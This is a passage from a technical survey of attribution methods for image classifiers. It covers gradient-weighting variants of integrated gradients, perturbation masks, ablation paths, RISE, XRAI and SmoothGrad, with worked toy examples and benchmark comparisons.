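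Singhi and Kumari also point out that the geometric argument relies on a linear approximation, which gets worse as steps get longer. In their experiments, IDGI was more sensitive to the number of steps than the methods it modifies. The completeness check can't detect this, because the weights sum to 1 and each δf is the true change in score, so the total is right even with a single step.

### A softmax over squared gradients

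Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG), the method of Myana and colleagues, turns the squared gradients into weights with a softmax:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The constant τ, the temperature, is greater than 0. The formula gives the most even weights (those with the highest entropy) among all weights whose weighted average of the squared gradients reaches a given minimum. The minimum determines τ. In the two-pixel step, equal weights give an average squared gradient of 5, and τ = 3 corresponds to a minimum of about 8.5. In practice, Myana and colleagues set τ directly, usually to 3, rather than choosing a minimum.

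| Method | Weights | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.2 |
| IDGI | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.2 |
| ERIG, τ near 0 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.935, 0.065 | 0.187, 0.013 | 0.2 |
| ERIG, very large τ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |

As τ approaches 0, the pixel with the steepest slope takes each step's whole change, so a single noisy gradient can dominate. As τ grows, all pixels' shares become equal, whatever the picture shows. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000. Ranking and localisation were best at intermediate values, while their measure of noise kept improving as τ rose. This is to be expected, since a uniform map has no noise, even though it also contains no information about the picture.

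The effect of setting τ = 3 depends on the units. If the image stores brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each slope is 255 times smaller, and ERIG with τ = 3 divides the same step into 0.1 and 0.1. IDGI's weights stay the same because the common factor cancels. Switching from a logit to a probability also changes the size of the gradients, and so the effective τ.

The number of pixels matters too. Suppose one of the 150,528 values in a photograph has a slope of 3 and all the others have a slope of 0. IDGI gives that value the whole change. ERIG with τ = 3 gives it about 0.013% and spreads the rest evenly over values that have no effect at that point. Because exp(0) is 1, no weight is zero, so ERIG violates sensitivity(b). An even spread doesn't alter the ranking, but it means that readers can't treat the attributions as shares of the evidence.

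Real gradients may be large enough to avoid this extreme. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Myana and colleagues found that ERIG's weights were about as concentrated as IDGI's where the score changed quickly, and most even where it was flat. Lowering τ steadily along the path made most evaluation scores worse. This schedule reaches its lowest τ near the target, where the score is flat and concentrated weights amplify noise.

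### What the stability theorem guarantees

Small changes to a photograph can alter an attribution map a lot while leaving the prediction the same. Myana and colleagues prove a bound on this for ERIG on the straight line. Let L be the steepest possible slope of the score, K the fastest possible rate at which its gradient changes, D the length of the path and h the size of a small change to the target image. The change in the map has two parts:

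1. The score's changes along the path differ, while the weights stay the same. The size of this part is at most (L + ½KD) × h.
2. The weights differ, while the score's changes stay the same. The size of this part is at most L²KDh/(2τ), apart from terms of order h².

The second bound comes from tracing the change in the image through the formula. At position α on the path, the image moves by αh, so the gradient changes by at most Kαh and the squared gradients by at most about 2LKαh. A softmax with temperature τ multiplies this change by at most 1/(2τ), so the weights change by at most LKαh/τ. The score changes at a rate of at most LD along the path, and α averages ½, so the bound is L²KDh/(2τ). With L = 2, K = 4 and D = 3, the first bound is 8h and the second is 24h/τ, which equals 8h at τ = 3 and 0.8h at τ = 30.

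These are upper bounds, and nobody can compute L and K for most deep networks, so a user can't choose τ from the theorem. ReLU networks also have no finite K, because their gradients jump. Myana and colleagues handle this by applying the theorem to a slightly smoothed copy of the network.

More basically, the theorem can't show that the variation ERIG suppresses was noise, because dividing every change equally among the pixels would make the second part exactly zero. Myana and colleagues accept that this variation also carries information that distinguishes pixels, and warn that stability alone doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

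### Is less noise worth the lost signs?

IDGI and ERIG can still produce negative attributions, but only from steps where the score falls, so a negative value doesn't identify evidence against the class. In the eye-disease network discussed earlier, IG gave the rims of lesions positive values and the interiors negative ones. IDGI and ERIG would give both regions positive values wherever the score rises along the path.

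Losing the sign can also change the ranking. Suppose three pixels with slopes 3, −2 and 1 each brighten by 0.1. IG gives them 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and IDGI gives them about 0.13, 0.06 and 0.01. IDGI therefore ranks the second pixel, which lowered the score, above the third, which raised it. ERIG with τ = 3 produces the same order as IDGI.

IDGI and ERIG also violate linearity. For the two scores 3x₁ and −x₂, IDGI gives (0.3, 0) and (0, −0.1) when both inputs rise by 0.1. For the sum of the scores, it gives (0.18, 0.02) instead of (0.3, −0.1). Yang and colleagues reply that people usually explain complex nonlinear networks, not linear combinations of models. But someone who asks why a classifier prefers "dog" to "cat" is asking about a difference between two logits. IG on a fixed path lets them subtract one logit's map from the other's, while IDGI and ERIG need a separate run on the difference.

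The best argument for dropping the signs is that rankings seem to improve without them. Myana and colleagues tested a version of ERIG that multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. In the two-pixel step, this version gives 0.187 and −0.013, which no longer sum to 0.2. Its maps overlapped more with the labelled objects than the unsigned version's, but did worse on ranking and stability. The proposed explanation is that gradients on the background often change sign along the path and cancel, while those on the object are steadier. If so, the sign at any single point is a poor guide to a pixel's importance, although a sign that stays the same along the path may still be informative.

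The reduction in noise is probably worth it for someone who only wants to know which pixels matter most, but not for someone who wants to know what counts against the class. On the straight line, both methods compute the same gradients as IG, so software can save a signed IG map from the same run with almost no extra computation. If a region is strong on the IDGI map but clearly negative on the IG map, fading it in lowered the score.

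## Masks and ablation paths that keep or destroy the classification

Someone who only needs to know which pixels matter most can replace parts of the photograph with the baseline and search for the replacements that preserve the classification longest or destroy it soonest. This doesn't require dividing the change in score among the pixels. The result is a mask or a sequence of masks, which anyone can check by running the classifier on the masked images.

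In this example, an image has four pixels. Its class score is 1 if the baseline has replaced at most half of pixel 1, and 0 if it has replaced more. The other three pixels don't affect the score.

### The smallest mask that changes the score

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) set up this search in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A mask m has one number mᵤ for each pixel u, where 0 keeps the target's pixel and 1 replaces it. (Their own numbering runs the other way.) The masked image x(m) has the pixels

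(1 − mᵤ) × xᵤ + mᵤ × xᵤ′

The deletion version looks for a small mask that ruins the score, and the preservation version for a large mask that leaves it high:

Deletion: minimise f(x(m)) + λ × Σᵤ mᵤ

Preservation: minimise −f(x(m)) + λ × Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ)

The constant λ is the penalty per pixel. In the four-pixel picture, deletion replaces just over half of pixel 1 and nothing else, which adds a penalty of about 0.5λ and lowers the rest of the objective by 1. Preservation replaces everything except half of pixel 1. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the reduction, so deletion replaces nothing and preservation replaces the whole picture.

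Deletion and preservation masks differ more when the evidence is redundant. If either ear is enough to identify a dog, a deletion mask has to cover both ears, while a preservation mask needs to keep only one.

Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, noise and blur as replacements, and mostly used blur. They widen the blur as mᵤ grows instead of blending two images. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, possibly because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce show more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

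### Why the mask has to be smooth

Without constraints, the search tends to find adversarial masks, which fool the classifier without removing the evidence. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp edges to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Such masks expose a weakness of the classifier, but they don't explain why it recognised the object in the original photograph.

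Fong and Vedaldi use three remedies. They optimise a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarge it, shift the image by a few random pixels so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment, and penalise total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. In a strip of eight pixels with four replaced, the mask changes value seven times if replaced and kept pixels alternate, twice if the replaced pixels form a block in the middle, and once if the block is at one end. The penalty therefore favours blocks over scattered pixels, and also favours the edges of a picture.

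### A fixed area instead of a price

The score, the area and the smoothness have different units, so a given λ has no clear meaning. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) remove the trade-off in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They fix the share of the picture that the mask keeps, say 10%, and search for the mask of that size with the highest score. Repeating this for several sizes gives the extremal perturbation, the smallest kept region whose score reaches a threshold, such as the logit of the unaltered photograph. In the four-pixel picture, if masks are all-or-nothing, the extremal region is pixel 1, a quarter of the area.

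The method holds the mask's area fixed by sorting its values and penalising any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. It keeps the mask smooth by building it from soft-edged discs and taking the largest value wherever discs overlap, which leaves the middle of a region intact. An ordinary blur would leave small regions half faded.

The regions can score higher than the full picture. In a photograph of a porcupine, for example, the best 15% had a higher logit than the whole. On 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, the score never fell as the kept area grew towards the extremal size, although the search covered only six sizes. Fong and colleagues also conclude that no smaller region would reach the threshold, but this follows only if the search finds the best mask of every size, which gradient descent can't guarantee. Their claim to have removed all tunable settings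 is also overstated, since Sagemüller and Verdier count at least five fixed constants in their examples.

### I-GOS and iGOS++

Mask optimisation also has a saturation problem. In the four-pixel picture, replacing a little of any pixel doesn't change the output, so the gradient at the unmasked image is zero and gradient descent can't start. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that covers a central disc large enough to suppress the class.

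Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) borrow from IG in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*. Their method, I-GOS, chooses each step by averaging the score's gradients at 20 points between the current masked image and the baseline, but uses ordinary gradients for the penalties on area and roughness. The score is known to be low at the baseline, so the method heads in that direction while the penalties restrain the mask. There is no proof that the procedure converges, because the combined direction isn't the gradient of the objective. In practice, it took about 13 steps and 6 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, against 17 seconds for the original method, and reached a lower value of the objective at all three settings tested.

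Qi and colleagues also add fresh noise to the image at each of the 20 points, to make adversarial masks harder to find. Their results on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG19 show what these precautions do:

| Method, at 224 × 224 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| I-GOS without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
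| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |
| IG | 0.066 | 0.255 |

Dropping the smoothness penalty slightly improves the deletion score but makes the insertion score much worse. This pattern is typical of an adversarial mask: removing its pixels is enough to break the classification, but keeping only those pixels doesn't preserve it. For a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the version without noise seems to have cut through each leg, while the version with noise covered the legs completely.

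Adversarial masks remained a problem for I-GOS at high resolution. According to *iGOS++* (2020), earlier work only studied the effect of removing evidence. Its method therefore optimises deletion and insertion together, looking for a region that lowers the score when removed and raises it when shown alone. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the research group behind both methods, reports that the insertion score rose from 59% to 72% for fine masks and from 66% to 73% for 7 × 7 masks.

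The newer method also multiplies the smoothness penalty for a change in the mask between neighbouring pixels by e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the difference in their colours and σ is a constant. The factor is 1 for identical colours and 0.37 when d equals σ, so the mask can change sharply at an object's outline but not in the middle of an evenly coloured area.

Fine masks can reveal things that coarse maps miss. On chest X-rays, iGOS++ sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, while Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted a vague area of the chest. The researchers confirmed that the classifier could diagnose COVID-19 in some patients from the characters alone. Removing the characters from the data made the classifier generalise much better.

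### From single masks to an ablation path

Fong and colleagues run a separate search for every area, so a patch that belongs to the best 10% of a picture may be missing from the best 20%. Their masks therefore don't give an order of removal. Sagemüller and Verdier optimise all the masks together as one ablation path. Write φ(t) for the mask at position t, with t = 0 at the target and t = 1 at the baseline. An ablation path meets three conditions:

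- Boundary conditions: φ(0) is 0 for every pixel and φ(1) is 1 for every pixel.
- Monotonicity: the replaced share of a pixel never falls, so nothing comes back after its removal.
- Constant area speed: the average of φ(t) over all pixels is t, so a quarter of the picture has gone at t = 0.25.

Any path that meets the first two conditions can be re-timed to meet the third, which Sagemüller and Verdier regard as a convention. The third condition still matters for scoring, because without it a path could stay at the target for 90% of the time and appear to preserve the classification very well.

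The straight line is the ablation path φ(t) = t.

### Four ways to score a path

The retaining score is the average class score along the path, with f as a probability:

R(φ) = ∫₀¹ f(x(φ(t))) dt

The dissipating score is D(φ) = 1 − R(φ), and it rewards a path that destroys the classification early.

In the four-pixel picture, the straight-line path has replaced half of pixel 1 at t = 0.5, so its retaining score is 0.5. A path that removes pixel 1 last replaces the other three pixels by t = 0.75 and half of pixel 1 by t = 0.875. No path can do better, because by then this path has removed as much as possible without losing the class. A path that removes pixel 1 first loses the class at t = 0.125.

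| Path | Retaining | Dissipating | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pixel 1 last | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| Pixel 1 first | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The contrastive score, R(φ) + D(1 − φ), also uses the opposite of each masked image, which shows only what the path has removed so far. A good path keeps the evidence for the class in the remaining part and leaves none in the removed part.

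This helps with redundant evidence. Suppose that the score is 1 while at least half of pixel 1 or at least half of pixel 2 remains, and 0 otherwise. Removing the pixels in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 or in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 gives a retaining score of 0.875, although the second order discards useful evidence at the start. The contrastive score is 1.5 for the first order and only 1 for the second, because in the second order the removed part contains enough of pixel 2 to be classified correctly almost from the beginning.

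The boundary-straddling method optimises two paths together, one for retaining the class and one for dissipating it, and rewards them for staying close to each other. At each t, the retaining path should then lie just inside the region of images that the classifier assigns to the class, and the dissipating path just outside it. Whatever still differs between the two masks shows what tips the classification. (The printed formula adds the distance between the paths to a score that is to be maximised, so its weight has to be negative.)

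### Searching for the path

The algorithm starts from the straight line and repeats the following steps:

1. At about 20 positions t, compute the class score of the masked image and its gradient with respect to the mask.
2. Adjust the gradient so that following it leaves the masked area unchanged, and move the mask a step along it. The pixel that changes most moves by at most 0.7.
3. Smooth each mask with a Gaussian filter.
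4. Push the mask values towards 0 or 1, to avoid half-faded images. At a strength of 0.8, for example, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.21 and a value of 0.75 becomes 0.79.
5. For the boundary-straddling method, shrink the small differences between the two paths and leave the large ones.
6. Wherever a pixel's replaced share falls along the path, flatten that stretch. Then re-time the path to restore constant area speed.

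(Sagemüller and Verdier's pseudocode subtracts the step, which suits the dissipating score. The retaining score needs the opposite sign.)

The search needs about 50 rounds, so finding a path takes roughly 1,000 gradient evaluations. It can stop at a local optimum.

### From a path to one map

A path contains far more information than a map. A user can step through it and watch the class score at every stage. But comparisons with other methods require a single map, so Sagemüller and Verdier give three ways to reduce a path to a map.

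Averaging the masks, with the sign reversed so that important pixels get high values, gives the share of the path for which each pixel is kept. The class-transition map uses the last mask at which the explained class still ranks first or, if that class never ranks first, the mask that gives it the highest score. Contrastive averaging, which is used with the boundary-straddling method, averages the difference between the two masks.

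In the four-pixel picture, let the retaining path remove pixel 1 last, let the dissipating path remove it first, and let the other pixels fade together. High values again mark important pixels:

| Reduction | Pixel 1 | Each other pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, retaining path | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Class transition, retaining path | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contrastive averaging, no shrinking | 0.75 | −0.25 |

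Averaging gives 0.375 to pixels that have no effect, because every pixel survives for part of the path. In a photograph, these values also depend on the order in which irrelevant pixels happen to disappear, far from the point where the class changes. The class-transition map avoids this and did better in tests, but it depends on the class being lost at one clear point. Sagemüller and Verdier suggest that, in critical applications, a path with no such point should be discarded.

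### IG, pixel rankings and single masks as special cases

Sagemüller and Verdier show that IG appears when one asks how to improve the straight line. The effect of replacing slightly more of pixel u at position t is (xᵤ′ − xᵤ) × ∂f/∂xᵤ, taken at the half-faded image there. Averaging this over the path gives

(xᵤ′ − xᵤ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵤ dt = −IGᵤ

The paper describes the average as exactly the integrated gradient, but the sign is reversed because the paper writes x₀ for the target and x₁ for the baseline. If a pixel's attribution is 0.3, replacing an extra 0.1 of that pixel at every point along the path lowers the retaining score by about 0.03. An IG map therefore indicates which pixels to remove later, based only on the straight-line path. The path search applies the gradient separately at each position and then continues from the updated path, so it can respond to the effects of removing earlier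 pixels.

A ranking of pixels from any method also defines a path, which completely removes pixels one at a time from lowest-ranked to highest, with tied pixels removed together. The retaining score of this path equals the area under the insertion curve, because both use the same images, in reverse order, that keep only the top-ranked pixels. If insertion and deletion fill in the same baseline, the contrastive score is 1 plus the insertion area minus the deletion area. By this formula, Qi and colleagues' results on ResNet-50 correspond to a contrastive score of 1.54 for I-GOS. A method that searches for a high contrastive score therefore has the same kind of built-in advantage as SAMP on insertion and deletion tests.

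Mask optimisation is the case in which f is always 0 or 1. If the class is lost only once along the path, for example at t = 0.875, the path's retaining score is 0.875. The mask's area at that point is also 0.875, because the path has constant area speed. Maximising the score then means finding the largest area that can be removed without losing the class, as in the preservation version of mask optimisation. The two problems are not fully equivalent, because a mask only has to preserve the class in one image, whereas a path must also preserve it in every earlier image.

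### RISE's random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses thousands of random masks instead of searching for one. It runs the classifier on the image under each mask, then averages the masks, weighted by the class scores. In effect, a pixel's value is the average score of the images that keep it. If each of the four pixels is kept or removed at random, the images that keep pixel 1 all score 1, and those that keep any other pixel score 0.5 on average, so the map is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

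Sagemüller and Verdier see a resemblance between RISE and the boundary-straddling method, because both use many images on either side of the point where the class changes. RISE needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, and because it averages over thousands of masks, an adversarial mask is unlikely to dominate the result. But when Qi and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50, each a random 7 × 7 grid, RISE took 62 seconds per image, ten times as long as I-GOS. It came close to I-GOS on insertion, 0.564 to 0.585, but was far behind on deletion, 0.120 to 0.042, which they attributed to its diffuse maps. RISE did better than I-GOS in the pointing game, partly because I-GOS works poorly when the classifier gives the labelled object a very low score.

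### How ablation paths do in the pointing game

Sagemüller and Verdier tested ablation paths with ResNet50 on the first 1,000 images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and of COCO. The difficult images are a subset in which the object is small and has other objects around it. These are the percentages of hits.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 70.9 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
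| Grad-CAM | 90.5 | 80.4 | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| Ablation paths | 84.3 | 64.8 | 49.3 | 41.0 |

In the pointing game, ablation paths clearly beat the centre baseline but score lower than Grad-CAM, especially on the difficult VOC images. On the complete datasets, Fong and colleagues report 88.9% on VOC and 56.5% on COCO for extremal perturbations, and 86.4% and 54.7% for RISE. Sagemüller and Verdier don't consider the pointing game decisive, since a miss can also mean that the classifier uses the background. They leave open whether their lower scores come from unstable optimisation, a limit of the approach or greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier.

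The figures for ablation paths come from the best variant, which they picked using the first 100 images. The results on those images show how much the choice matters:

| Variant | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 71.4 | 26.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 48.9 |
| Retaining score | 44.0 | 30.2 |
| Contrastive score | 52.4 | 32.5 |
| Contrastive score, image edges suppressed | 76.4 | 40.6 |
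| Boundary-straddling | 72.2 | 48.3 |

(COCO scores are lower here than on 1,000 images partly because the software counts classes that don't occur in the sample as complete failures.)

The plain retaining score does worse on VOC images than always pointing at the centre. An early trial looked better, scoring 83% on ImageNet's pictures of bees, but Sagemüller and Verdier couldn't find settings that worked on mixed datasets.

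A proposed explanation for the failure is the shape of the region that the classifier assigns to a class. Thin folds of this region seem to extend far from its main part, and a retaining path can follow one of them almost to the baseline. The path then gets a nearly perfect score, although the last pixels it keeps have little to do with the original classification. Two paths that have to stay close together, on opposite sides of the region's boundary, are less likely to follow such a fold.

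Smoothing the masks helps, but the right amount is hard to know in advance. Too little leaves the maps noisy, while too much makes the kept region drift to the edge or corner of the picture, where a smooth mask has fewer sides inside the picture. In one photograph of a dog, the mask still kept enough of the head for the classifier, but its maximum lay in front of the nose. Suppressing the edges of the map raises the contrastive method's VOC score from 52.4% to 76.4%, but the method then misses objects that are at the edge.

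The path scores can help a user choose how much smoothing to apply. With weak smoothing, the boundary-straddling scores on 100 COCO images included a cluster of suspiciously high values. The cluster disappeared when the filter reached a width of 5 pixels, and pointing accuracy peaked at 7 pixels. A user without labelled objects could therefore increase the smoothing until the cluster disappears.

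Sagemüller and Verdier call the method faithful because every point on a path is an actual input whose score the user can inspect. They add that the path may still show only adversarial behaviour and that, as with all methods of this kind, someone could design a classifier to detect masked images and treat them differently. They suggest using ablation paths together with a fast and stable method such as Grad-CAM.

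### Learning one ranking, or finding several regions

A later method gets a sequence of growing masks from a single map. In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, gave each pixel a priority sᵤ and derived the kept share of the pixel from it:

kept share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵤ − c)))

Lowering the cut-off c reveals more of the picture. The method picks 20 cut-offs so that the mask areas are evenly spaced over the full range, and adjusts the priorities to raise the logit of the kept parts and lower the logit of their complements. A larger mask never fades a pixel that a smaller one keeps, so the path is monotone without a repair step. The priorities themselves are the attribution map, which avoids the choice between averaging and class transition. However, all the masks share one ranking of the pixels, while a general ablation path can fade pixels at different speeds.

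The results are promising but limited to small images. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 pixels), Singh and Namboodiri's method had an insertion score of 0.677 and a deletion score of 0.151, against 0.543 and 0.273 for IG. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it sometimes did worse than older gradient methods. The method optimises insertion and deletion directly, and they compared it with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations only through example maps, so it isn't clear that learning a whole order improves on learning single masks.

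A search on a coarse grid can work without gradients. The iGOS++ group divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and looked for small sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full image. They used beam search, which extends the most promising combinations of patches step by step. For about 80% of the photographs, a fifth of the area or less was enough. Beam search found smaller sets than I-GOS did, which suggests that gradient-based searches often stop too early.

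About 30% of the photographs had more than one sufficient set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. A retaining path through such a photograph has to drop one of the sets early, so its map may make the discarded region look unimportant. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* also reports a user study on such photographs, in which people predicted how the classifier would respond when part of the image was covered. Single maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS didn't help them significantly. A diagram showing several sufficient sets and the effect of removing a patch or two from each raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%, though they took about 70% longer to answer.

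## From pixel scores to regions

A mask marks out regions directly. IG and its variants instead assign a signed number to every colour value in the photograph. Software has to condense these numbers before anyone can claim that the classifier relied on a dog's head rather than the grass, and each step in condensing them changes the claim.

### Signs and colour channels

Adding up the attributions of a pixel's three colour channels preserves completeness. The total is the pixel's share of f(x) − f(x′), and the totals of all the pixels in a region add up to the region's share. Taking absolute values breaks completeness, and the result depends on whether the software takes them before or after adding. The earlier pixel with +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 gets 0 if the software adds first, but 0.6 if it takes absolute values first.

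The ranking of two regions can also reverse depending on whether we sum signed or absolute pixel attributions. Suppose the score rises by 0.9 between baseline and target, and only two four-pixel regions receive any attribution. The dog's head gets +0.3, +0.2, +0.2 and +0.1, and a patch of grass gets +0.5, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.3. The head ranks first by signed sum (0.8 to 0.1), but the grass ranks first by absolute sum (1.7 to 0.8).

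| Values added up | Head | Grass | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.8 | 0.1 | Head |
| Absolute | 0.8 | 1.7 | Grass |
| Positive only | 0.8 | 0.9 | Grass |
| Positive only, capped at 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Head |

The signed sums show that the head accounts for most of the rise. The absolute sums show that the grass pixels had larger effects, which mostly cancelled. Both are true, but readers can't tell from a heatmap alone which sum it shows. Discarding the negative values is the most misleading option here, because it attributes 0.9, the entire rise in the score, to the grass.

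Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. This reason is weaker for IG, which multiplies the slope by the pixel's change from the baseline. With a slope of −0.5 and a white baseline, a ball pixel of brightness 0.1 gets −0.9 × −0.5 = +0.45. With a slope of +0.5 and a black baseline, a ball pixel of brightness 0.9 also gets +0.45. So with a suitable baseline, the sign of an IG value carries information that the sign of a gradient may not.

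### Clipping, blurring and overlaying

Smilkov and colleagues warn that a map may look almost entirely black without the usual cap at the 99th percentile. But the cap gives the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 × 224 map, the same full brightness, even if one of them has fifty times the attribution of another. Software also tends to stretch each map to the full colour range, so a map whose attributions add up to a rise of 0.01 can look as vivid as one whose attributions add up to a rise of 10.

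Blurring the finished map moves credit between neighbouring pixels. If three adjacent pixels have attributions of 0, 0.9 and 0, averaging over the three gives the middle pixel 0.3 and spreads the rest onto pixels that had no effect. Blurring signed values makes the grass in the example nearly disappear, while blurring absolute values turns it into a bright patch.

The photograph itself can make an attribution map look sharp. Smilkov and colleagues point out that when a map is multiplied by the image, a black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the result, even if the map had none. IG with a black baseline includes this multiplication, so some of its detail comes from the photograph rather than the classifier's gradients. Laying a semi-transparent map over the photograph has a similar effect, because the viewer sees the object's outline through a vague patch of colour.

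### How XRAI builds regions

XRAI avoids single pixels by ranking whole segments of the photograph. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, noticed that in a picture of a cat and a dog, the IG values for "cat" were mixed everywhere, but summed to a positive number over the cat and a negative one over the dog. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour six times, from fine to coarse. Drop segments smaller than 20 pixels, and widen the others by 5 pixels so that they include their edges.
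2. Compute IG with a black baseline and with a white one, and combine the two maps.
3. Start with an empty mask. For each unused segment, add up the signed attributions of the pixels it would add to the mask, and divide by their number.
4. Add the segment with the highest density to the mask, and repeat until the mask covers the picture or no segments remain.

The order in which segments enter the mask is the ranking. The six divisions overlap, so an eye can enter before the head that contains it. Suppose the eye has 100 pixels and a total attribution of 2, the snout 200 pixels and 3, the whole head 1,000 pixels and 8, and the grass 2,000 pixels and 9. The eye enters first and the snout second. The choice between the grass and the rest of the head then depends on how the method computes density:

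| Next segment | Density of the new pixels (per 1,000) | Density of the enlarged mask (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the head | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Grass | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The grass enters before the rest of the head under the first measure and after it under the second. Kapishnikov and colleagues report results for the second measure but note that the first can work better. Under both measures, a region's rank depends on its density of attribution rather than its share of the score, which is largest for the grass.

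Two of their arguments for the method are too strong. They combine black and white baselines because a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, which is meant to give every pixel an equal chance. But the changes from black and from white have opposite signs, so if the score has a constant slope with respect to a pixel of brightness 0.5, the pixel's two attributions cancel. Mid-grey pixels can therefore still get zero attribution. They also use completeness to explain why the dog gets a negative sum. Adding the cat raises the score to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so they give the dog a share of −0.4. But completeness only requires the shares to add up to 0.6, and −0.4 is the dog's share on a path that adds the cat first. IG fades in both animals together, so for a score of c(1 − 0.4d), with c for the cat and d for the dog, it gives the cat 0.8 and the dog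 −0.2.

The original evaluation starts from a blurred photograph and sharpens the highest-ranked areas first. It plots the classifier's accuracy, or its probability for the original class relative to the unblurred photograph, against the compressed file size of the partly sharpened image. These are the areas under the curves on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
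|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and IG with black and white baselines start from the same attributions, so the large gap between them comes from grouping pixels into regions. XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM is tiny, and Grad-CAM does better in the first column, although Kapishnikov and colleagues claim that XRAI outperforms every other method. Plotting against file size also helps region methods, because scattered sharp pixels compress badly and a speckled map therefore takes up more file size for the same number of pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size partly because a plot against area would penalise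 coherent regions, and they argue that people find cluttered maps harder to read. Legibility is a reasonable goal, but a map that is easier to read isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

A clear region can also mislead readers. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) applied XRAI to a model that predicts whether people will see a screen element as tappable. The map for a button may highlight nearby text that isn't tappable, because removing the text would probably change the model's prediction for the button. The paper also warns that summarising by region can leave out important details.

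### SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies

SmoothGrad smooths a map by changing the photograph. It adds random noise ε to the target n times, computes a map for each copy, and averages the maps. For the plain gradient, this is

SGᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They attribute speckle to slopes that fluctuate over tiny distances. As they moved from a photograph to a copy that looked identical to the human eye, the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly.

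Averaging signed maps removes fluctuations. If a pixel's slope is +0.4 in half of the copies and −0.4 in the other half, its average is 0, so a pixel with a steady slope of 0.1 ranks above it. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the first pixel averages 0.4 and ranks higher.

With many noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average approaches the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier f, whose score for x is the average of f over noisy versions of x. Smoothing doesn't fix saturation unless the noise reaches beyond the flat region. In the one-input example from the start, with the target at 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope is still 0 at practically every noisy copy.

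Combining SmoothGrad with IG changes the total that the attributions must sum to under completeness. The attributions for each noisy copy sum to f(x + ε) − f(x′), so the averaged map sums to the mean score of the noisy copies minus the baseline's score. If the dog logit is 12 for the photograph, 9 on average for the noisy copies and 2 for the baseline, the averaged map sums to 7, while IG on the original photograph would sum to 10.

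The noise also takes pixels outside the valid range. For a black pixel, half of all draws are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add their own noise to the map, and puts their proportion as high as 12.6%.

### Paths through internal layers

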